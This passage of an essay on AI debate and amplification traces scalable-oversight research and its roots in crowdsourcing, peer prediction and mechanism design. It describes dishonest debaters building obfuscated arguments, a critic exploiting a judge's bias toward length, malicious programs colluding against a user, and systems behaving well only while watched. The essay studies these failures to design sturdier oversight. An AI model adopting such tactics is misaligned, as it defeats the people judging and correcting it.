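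Adding a critic largely prevented this. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent with the critic and 72.6 per cent without it, compared with 77.3 per cent when the model trained on the correct answers. The gain is small, but accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. This matters more when there is no answer key, because nobody would know when to stop training.

In early trials, the critic learned to write longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit its objections to between 50 and 150 words. They think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them, but acknowledge that a short limit can keep a critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

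The solver in this experiment chose its own answer, as Irving and colleagues intended. But the critic gained whatever the solver lost, so it benefited whenever the judge rejected a solution, even a correct one. Some versions of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but its reward gave it no incentive to do so, and in practice it acted as a prosecutor. Irving and colleagues had hoped to avoid having any player whose job is to fool the judge, but in this design the critic has that job whenever the solver is right.

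### Flaws that neither side can find

In the prime-counting game, Bob always knows which half of the range contains the lie, but OpenAI's human debaters often did not know which part of an argument was false. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

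Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. An honest debater says that it has prime factors and cites a standard test. The dishonest one says that it has none below some number *X* and none above *X*, so it has none at all. The honest debater knows that one of these statements must be false, but finding out which could amount to factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano admit that a judge could probably learn to distrust this trick. They were more worried by the physics debates, where dishonest arguments looked much like honest ones. A debater can construct such an argument by picking a plausible supporting claim that has about an even chance of being false if the answer is wrong, then defending it with another, and so on. After enough steps, some of the claims are probably false, but the debater doesn't know which.

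When a dishonest debater makes a long argument with a flaw that nobody can find, the honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is sound. So a dishonest debater can win whether the judge accepts every argument in which nobody can find a flaw or rejects every argument that might contain one.

This is a question about the burden of proof. The arbitrator in Shin's model had to know which side would be more likely to have proof if it were right, and here the judge has to know whether the opponent would have found a flaw if there were one. Barnes and Christiano say that the problem arises when the honest debater can't persuade the judge that the opponent would have found it. Having the debaters write out every step doesn't solve this. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a computation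 that is short for an AI system can become impossibly long when each step has to be simple enough for a person to judge.

Theorists have since tried to design games that real debaters could play. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras dropped the assumption that the honest side has almost unlimited computing power, but their method works for a narrower range of problems. The same three researchers proposed another in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true instead of having to say which one is false. If Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, she can't reliably exploit errors in his estimates. The method requires arguments whose conclusions would still hold despite small errors in the supporting claims.

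*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) turns that requirement into a rule of debate. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support the claim, so she has misdescribed at least 17 of her 66. Bob doesn't need to know which ones, because checking one of the 66 at random gives him a better than one in four chance of exposing her. But if Alice says that exactly 50 papers support the claim, a single error could overturn her conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new rule, he can instead win by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors.

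The same process can continue through several levels. If each of the 99 claims rests on 99 others, and each of those on 99 more, there are 970,299 claims at the bottom. If Bob has a one in four chance of choosing a false claim at each level, he catches a lie in one debate out of 64. The chance that he misses it in all of 300 debates is less than 1 per cent. Li and colleagues prove that honesty is then the best policy for each side whatever the other does, which is a stronger guarantee than prover-estimator debate offers. They also prove that no method can do substantially better without further assumptions about how human judgment works.

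The rule places the burden of proof on whoever offers a fragile argument. Li and colleagues consider this natural because people should distrust a conclusion that depends on many uncertain judgments all being right. But Barnes and Christiano had found that honest arguments could also be long and fragile, and they believed many important decisions have no justification that is either short or robust. If they are right, the new game will reject some true answers. This is safer than accepting false ones, but it leaves the judge without help on those questions.

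*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the judge needs to read very little of a debate's transcript. Alice writes out an entire calculation, Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a calculation with about a million steps, the judge reads 20 binary digits to find the step and three more to check it. The paper also calls this cross-examination, although nobody asks a question. The method saves the judge's time, but it doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments because it relies on Bob always being able to find the mistake.

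The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 sketch of a safety case, by Buhl and colleagues, relies on several of these ideas. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to use, and this one argues that debate training could help make a system honest. According to Elasky and colleagues, it assumes that debate supplies a trustworthy reward, that training converges, that the models explore enough possible behaviour during training, and that obfuscated arguments don't defeat the judge. The Gemini experiment supports the assumption about rewards, but only for mathematics and with a cap on the critic's length. Li and colleagues' game deals with obfuscation where robust arguments exist, but nobody yet knows how many important questions have such arguments.

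## What alignment writers cited, knew and said

Paul Christiano helped write the founding papers on both amplification and debate, so it matters what he already knew about crowds, payments and opposing advocates. Filan (2021), who interviewed him for a podcast, says that in 2017 he finished a doctorate in learning theory, the mathematics of how well programs can learn from data, and then did alignment research at OpenAI. At the University of California, Berkeley, Christiano applied learning theory to online communities in which most members might be cheats.

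### Honest users in a dishonest crowd

Christiano's *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (2014) considers a community whose members can do one another favours. Suppose a favour costs the giver $1 and has a one in ten chance of being worth $15 to the receiver. The average benefit is $1.50, so everyone gains if everyone helps. But when a favour seems to fail, outsiders can't tell whether it was genuine but unlucky, the giver only pretended to do it, or the receiver is hiding the benefit. A cheat can therefore take favours for a long time without returning any.

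Christiano's protocol chooses which pairs of users should deal with each other. It allows every pair at first, then makes each pair's future dealings more or less likely based on past results. It also keeps a balance for each user in a digital currency and gives less weight to the gains of users with large debts. Christiano proves a limit on how much honest users lose while the protocol is learning. If everyone deals a thousand times as often, the limit rises only a hundredfold, so the loss per dealing becomes small. The limit depends on the share of honest users but not on the size of the community, and it holds even if all the dishonest users collude.

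This resembles mechanism design, but designers of payment rules usually assume that all participants are self-interested, and they try to make honesty profitable. Christiano assumes that some users will follow his instructions whatever happens, and he tries to protect them from the rest. He says the protocol is not incentive compatible for the honest users. He relies on the reputation system itself to encourage honest reports, "sidestepping another prominent issue in the existing literature". So by 2014 he knew that other researchers were working on how to reward honesty.

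Christiano's reference list includes nothing on peer prediction, though it cites two researchers who worked on it. Two of the papers are by Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami, and David Parkes co-wrote two more. Resnick helped invent the first peer prediction mechanism, and Parkes later worked on correlated agreement and the truth serum for small groups. The papers Christiano cites are about trust, fake accounts and freeloading. He names research by Awerbuch and Kleinberg on collaborative learning as his inspiration.

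In *Collaborative Prediction with Expert Advice*, Christiano (2016) extended the approach to people who pool their experience to make better predictions. Adding users to this method never does much harm, even if most of them are trying to mislead the others. The same year, in *Crowdsourcing moderation without sacrificing quality*, he proposed that a trusted moderator should judge only some of the comments in an online discussion. A model would learn to predict the moderator's verdicts on the rest, partly from ordinary users' ratings. The moderator is able to judge any of the comments but, like the owner of the cleaning robot, lacks the time to judge them all.

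### Betting on what the judge will believe

Christiano had meanwhile proposed a way for a busy judge to settle arguments between experts. In his post *Of arguments and wagers*, Alice believes a higher minimum wage would reduce poverty at a reasonable cost, while Bob thinks it would not. Both want to convince Judy, who knows less than they do and has little time.

Suppose hearing Alice and Bob out would take Judy an hour, which she values at $100. If each believes they have a two in three chance of persuading her, each should be willing to stake $200 to win $100. Judy accepts both bets and listens. The loser pays her $200 and she pays the winner $100, so she keeps $100 for her time whichever side she favours. If Alice and Bob instead settle on nearly the same odds, Judy doesn't need to listen, because she can infer from the odds how likely she would be to agree with Alice.

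The method saves much more time when Alice and Bob can also bet on the steps of an argument. If Alice summarises a study, Bob can offer a summary he considers fairer, and they can bet on which one Judy would find more helpful. Judy checks only the steps on which they still disagree enough to pay for her attention. Christiano suggests replacing dollars with "attention points", each worth perhaps a minute of Judy's time, so that an expert who runs out of points can't make any more claims. To limit the effect of luck in a dispute with 100 similar claims, he advises staking no more than a tenth of all the points on any one claim.

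In one of Christiano's examples, Alice and Bob argue about the number of trees in North America. They give separate figures for Canada, the United States and Mexico. If they disagree about the United States, they split it at the Mississippi, and they keep splitting until they are arguing about the trees on one hill. The 2018 debate paper uses the same procedure to count prime numbers. Christiano also requires Judy to interpret each claim as she would have understood it at the start, so Bob can't call an algorithm "efficient" and explain later that he meant it in a technical sense. Dishonest debaters tried to redefine their terms in this way in OpenAI's tests five years later.

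Christiano reposted the piece in 2020, dated it to 2014 and answered some objections. One reader pointed out that the odds might depend on which expert was richer and so more willing to take risks. Christiano replied that Judy could give both experts a large enough budget of minutes. The reader also worried that on questions with more than two possible answers, Alice and Bob might cooperate to mislead Judy, especially if they were AI systems. Christiano conceded that the scheme works only if one of the experts argues for the truth, and said that in general "you are banking on there being some density" of experts who do so because it is true. He had made the same assumption about online communities. Miller and colleagues did not need this assumption, because their scheme relied on reviewers wanting the money and expecting others to be honest.

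### Points, proposals and paid challenges

*Delegating to a mixed crowd*, another of Christiano's early posts on Arbital, turns the wagers into a complete mechanism for controlling AI systems. A user has ten programs, each about as capable as a person. One or two are probably helpful and the others may be malicious, but the user doesn't know which are which.

Each program receives a budget of points to spend on running faster. At any time, a program can propose an action, claim that the user would approve of it, and estimate how much the user would pay for the thinking behind it. Suppose one program proposes that a robot should move a crate, and asks for ten points. Any other program can challenge the action or the price. If no program objects, the robot moves the crate and the proposer gets the ten points. If another program objects that the crate is full of glass, the two argue and the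 user arbitrates. If the challenger wins, the robot leaves the crate alone and the proposer compensates the challenger.

The programs might have a huge number of very complicated arguments, so the user could not hear them all. Christiano therefore suggests that the programs wager points on what the user would believe after hearing both sides, so that the user can concentrate on claims where the programs strongly disagree. He guesses that the mechanism would work if and only if these arguments did. In that case, malicious programs that interfered with helpful ones would tend to lose points to them.

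The programs can also propose changes to the mechanism, so a helpful program that notices a loophole can suggest a repair straight away if it has enough points to persuade the user. In principle the same rules could govern people, or programs that want only to collect points, but Christiano warns that collusion would then become a significant concern. Ten programs that cared only about points could agree never to challenge one another, and the user would pay for every proposal. A website has the same problem if its reviewers all agree to say "good".

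In *Adversarial collaboration*, also on Arbital, Christiano imagines an employer whose staff are much smarter than the employer. If they design a computer chip layout, the employer can test it and pay them according to the result. But tests are not enough if they design an AI that will act on its own, because a badly intentioned system could behave well while anyone was watching. Christiano proposes having one team suggest an idea that the employer will like and a second team try to convince the employer that the idea is bad.

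Much of the post is about what could go wrong. The critics might always find some fault, so the employer should demand a serious one. They might also make emotional appeals or claim that the problem is too subtle to explain, and then the employer can reject the idea without rewarding them. If the employer allows several rounds, a new team should make the next proposal, because otherwise the original team could profit from having its first idea rejected. Ideally the critics would be smarter than the proposers and able to eavesdrop on their thinking. Christiano adds that two teams of machines might share a mental state. Irving and colleagues later suggested much the same for debate, with each AI system seeing the other's internal activity from earlier turns.

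None of the three posts names any earlier research on courts, crowds, prediction markets or mechanism design. *Adversarial collaboration* says only that parts of its proposal came from discussion with Katja Grace. The lack of citations is weaker evidence here than it would be in a journal article, since bloggers have no duty to survey the literature. Christiano also presented these schemes as rough ideas that needed testing.

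The posts are still the best evidence about where debate came from. By 2014 Christiano was describing contests in which opponents narrow a dispute until a weak judge can settle it, and he said the reason for them was the prospect of very intelligent machines. In *Delegating to a mixed crowd* he also hoped that repeating such a procedure would "amplify" slightly helpful agents into very helpful ones. The index of *Paul Christiano's AI control blog* lists that post and *Adversarial collaboration* alongside *Humans Consulting HCH*.

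### A co-author who had read about peer prediction

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared in June 2016, with Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, then at Stanford, among its six authors. The same month, Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) published *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, which presents a method for getting reliable ratings from a crowd in which most raters may be dishonest.

Suppose 10,000 students on an online course grade some of one another's essays, and the teacher wants to find the best tenth. Perhaps only one student in five grades reliably, and the others grade at random or conspire to promote their friends. The reliable students should roughly agree about which essays are best, forming a group of about 2,000. There can be at most five separate groups of that size, so the teacher can grade a small random selection of essays and trust the group that agrees with those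 grades.

Two students rarely grade the same essay, so nobody can compare their grading directly. The algorithm fills in the missing grades by looking for a few broad patterns of opinion that explain as many of the actual grades as possible. It also makes every student's list of top essays the same length, because otherwise a cheat who gave half the essays full marks would have more influence than an honest student who praised only one in ten.

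Steinhardt and his co-authors prove that neither the teacher nor any student has to do more work as the class grows. But the workload their proof requires is heavy for a small class. The number of grades required from each student rises about eightfold if the share of reliable students is halved, and about sixteenfold if the acceptable error is halved.

The teacher's own grades are essential if fewer than half the students are reliable. Without the teacher's grades, the cheats could copy the reliable students' pattern of grades exactly but apply it to different essays. Both groups would agree equally well among themselves, and nothing in the students' grades would show which group was honest.

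Steinhardt and colleagues call their problem closely related to peer prediction. They cite Miller and colleagues' mechanism and later ones by Dasgupta and Ghosh and by Shnayder and colleagues. They say such mechanisms typically assume that someone can observe raters' accuracy as they work, that raters rationally pursue payment, or that raters follow a simple statistical model. Their own method has no payments and doesn't try to make anyone honest. They name Christiano's papers on collaborative prediction as the work closest to theirs.

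*Concrete Problems* therefore had at least one author who knew Christiano's work and knew the peer prediction literature well enough to summarise its assumptions. The two papers address a similar problem, since the owner of the cleaning robot and the teacher can each judge a few cases carefully and need to apply that judgment to thousands. Christiano could have learned about peer prediction by asking a co-author or by reading a paper that singled out his own.

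That is good evidence of access, but it doesn't show that anyone used the ideas. *Concrete Problems* traces its discussion of limited feedback to an informal essay, not to research on crowds. Steinhardt did not co-write the amplification or debate papers, and Irving and colleagues don't include him among the many people they thank. His method would also have been hard to apply to their problem, because it treats the teacher's judgment as the standard, whereas amplification and debate are for questions that the judge can't answer alone even with plenty of time.

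### What the reference lists contain

"AI Safety via Debate", by Irving and colleagues, lists 33 references. About half are on machine learning and game-playing programs. Seven are psychological studies of how people's beliefs affect their judgment, cited in discussing whether human judges will be good enough. The paper cites an episode of the radio programme *Radiolab* for the rules of competitive debating. It cites nothing on legal procedure, the economics of persuasion, crowdsourcing or peer prediction.

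The most striking omission is legal research, because the paper compares debate with legal argument. Lind, Thibaut and Walker had published experiments on legal argument 45 years earlier. Irving and colleagues seem to have worked from general knowledge of courts rather than from this research.

They also say they "found debate while trying to better understand amplification". Their comparison of the two methods shows how this could have happened. They divide amplification into three roles. An answerer gives an answer, a questioner asks subquestions, and a checker uses the replies to reach a conclusion. In ordinary amplification, the questioner learns by imitating a person. If developers instead reward the questioner for helping the checker find inconsistencies in the answers, the questioner becomes the answerer's opponent and the checker becomes a judge.

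Complexity theory makes the same connection between debate and amplification. A perfectly played debate can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which has two equivalent definitions. PSPACE can be defined by games between opponents that last a reasonable number of turns, like debate, or by problems that are split repeatedly for a reasonable number of levels, like amplification. A researcher who understood amplification in these terms could have arrived at debate without thinking about courts.

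The comparison also gave them a reason to include an opponent. Suppose a traveller has 1,000 holiday destinations to choose from and can compare any two. Amplification needs about ten levels of subquestions to find the best, because each level of paired comparisons halves the number of destinations left. In a debate, Alice names one destination and Bob names a better one if he can. Two statements are enough, as long as Bob can find a better destination whenever there is one.

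This account is plausible, and Irving and colleagues gave it in the original paper, before anyone had raised a question of credit. But it leaves out Christiano's posts about wagers and opposing teams, which the paper doesn't cite either. Christiano co-authored the paper and almost certainly remembered his own posts, so in this case, at least, a missing citation doesn't mean that the idea was unknown to the group.

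The amplification paper, by Christiano and colleagues, is just as narrow. Its reference list has 24 entries, one of them a duplicate. Its related work section covers programs that learn games by improving on their own play, attempts to infer people's goals from their behaviour, debate, programs that learn algorithms, and neural networks with a recursive structure, but not crowdsourcing.

The paper's key assumption, in its discussion of realistic tasks, is that a person can coordinate several copies of a model to do better than one copy. It compares this to organising a team of people and notes, as support, that human organisations often do much better than individuals. It cites no study of organisations or crowds at this point. Seven years earlier, CrowdForge had compared an article by many workers with articles by individuals, and Soylent's designers had recorded how edits that made sense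 separately could fail to fit together. These results would have given the assumption some support and shown some of the ways it fails.

Christiano knew about crowdsourcing, since he had written about using it for moderation. OpenAI's debate team later considered Mechanical Turk workers as judges, and Saunders used Mechanical Turk to describe one picture of HCH, a reference he could expect his readers to recognise. But people can use Mechanical Turk, or refer to it, without having read the research on workflows. Nothing in the amplification paper suggests that this research contributed to the method.

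### Ought's question for economists

By 2019 Ought was describing its work in economists' terms. *Delegating open-ended cognitive work* sets aside practical matters such as user interfaces and training data to focus on "the mechanism design problem that is shared between human and ML experts". Ought wants to assume as little as possible about the experts, so that the same system will work for many kinds of agent. This makes most payment rules hard to use. Prelec's proof requires people to have a common prior, for instance, and Dasgupta and Ghosh's method requires a set of similar tasks.

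The same year, Christiano, who was a donor to Ought and a member of its board, wrote a post asking readers to support it. He argued that alignment needs a way to reward experts for revealing what they know. One reader replied that almost every institution needs the same thing, and asked whether there was already a large literature on it, with experiments. The reader had looked briefly at Ought's website and found no references to such work.

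Christiano appears to have written the answer himself. He acknowledged a large body of economics on how to pay people who act on someone else's behalf, but said that this research usually assumes the employer can eventually learn the truth or observe a result, perhaps only in part or at some cost. He knew of no economic work on cases without any external ground truth, apart from negative results that economists use to justify other assumptions. He doubted that Ought could use much from the field.

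This is wrong as a statement about the literature. The Bayesian truth serum and peer prediction were both about 15 years old by then, and both came with proofs that honesty could be an equilibrium without ground truth. These are positive results, and many of the people who proved them were economists or worked on economic theory. Dewatripont and Tirole had also shown how to pay advocates when pay could depend only on the decision, not on whether it was right.

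The practical judgment is easier to defend. Peer prediction usually needs many people to answer similar multiple-choice questions. Ought wanted to delegate questions such as whether a particular patient should have laser eye surgery, where each expert may write a long answer and the next patient's case is different. Peer prediction also gives a surgeon little reason to report something that every other surgeon has missed, which is the kind of knowledge Ought wanted.

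Another difficulty is malicious experts, whom Ought hired people to play in its experiments. A payment rule can't influence an expert who would rather mislead the patient than be paid. Even when experts want the money, a rule that compares only their reports can't stop them from coordinating on something other than the truth. Dewatripont and Tirole's advocates don't help with questions the judge can't understand, because the judge has to recognise solid evidence.

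Ought might have considered peer prediction and rejected it for these reasons, but the answer doesn't mention it. Its writer may not have known the field, may have forgotten it, or may have regarded it as computer science rather than economics. Peer prediction could have been useful even without solving the whole problem, because its researchers had already found several ways rewards for experts can go wrong. It also no longer requires short answers, since Qiu and colleagues' later method can score long ones.

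The answer's writer was more cautious about a different case, in which an employer can check the truth at a high price and some of the experts are malicious. The writer thought economists had not fully solved this either, but said someone would have to ask them to find out. Steinhardt and colleagues had addressed part of the problem in 2016, in a setting where a teacher can grade only a few essays and students might conspire. Their work was in machine learning rather than economics, and they did not consider how to pay anyone.

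The answer also claims that institutions in practice rely on experts they already trust, on a trusted person who can follow an expert's reasoning once it has been properly explained, or on seeing what happens in the end. This claim holds up better than the one about the literature. Courts mostly depend on a judge who can follow an explanation, and firms can often wait for results. Peer prediction is another possibility, but Lehmann's review did not yet recommend it.

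Other alignment writers wrote directly about the economics of delegation. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, which Tom Davidson co-wrote, compares the alignment problem with an employer's problem of getting workers to do what the employer wants. Economists measure the cost of failure by "agency rents", roughly the extra that workers gain at the employer's expense because the employer can't fully control them. The review thanks Christiano for his comments, so he also had some involvement with this part of economics.

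### Whom later researchers credit

Cross-examination is the clearest example of a legal-sounding idea in debate. Barnes and colleagues say a conversation with Chelsea Voss inspired their version, in which a debater questions an earlier copy of the opponent. They don't say whether she had courts in mind, though the name makes it likely that someone did. They also thank Andreas Stuhlmüller and others at Ought for helpful conversations, which is direct evidence that the two groups exchanged ideas while both were testing their methods on people.

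By 2023 researchers were tracing debate to the alignment literature. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman describes a research programme at Anthropic in which AI systems debate before a human judge. He credits a colleague, Tamera, with turning it into a coherent plan, and says it grew out of older ideas in alignment, especially the 2018 paper by Irving, Christiano and Amodei. He also mentions related work by Irving, Amanda Askell, Beth Barnes and Evan Hubinger, and says his team owes "a big debt to all of those things". Anthropic (2023), in an update on the experiments that autumn, also says the idea first appeared in the 2018 paper.

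Bowman's acknowledgment is strong evidence of borrowing, since he volunteered it while presenting the work. It also helps explain why the older fields are hard to see in later research on debate. A reader who follows his credits back to 2018 finds a paper that cites no legal scholars or economists of persuasion, and may reasonably conclude that there was no earlier work on the subject.

Researchers who started from the older fields have been more explicit about what they borrowed. Grunde-McLaughlin et al. name crowdsourcing workflows in their title, Chen et al. and Qiu et al. say whose mechanisms they adapted, and the forum post about Rule 403 proposed borrowing from the law of evidence.
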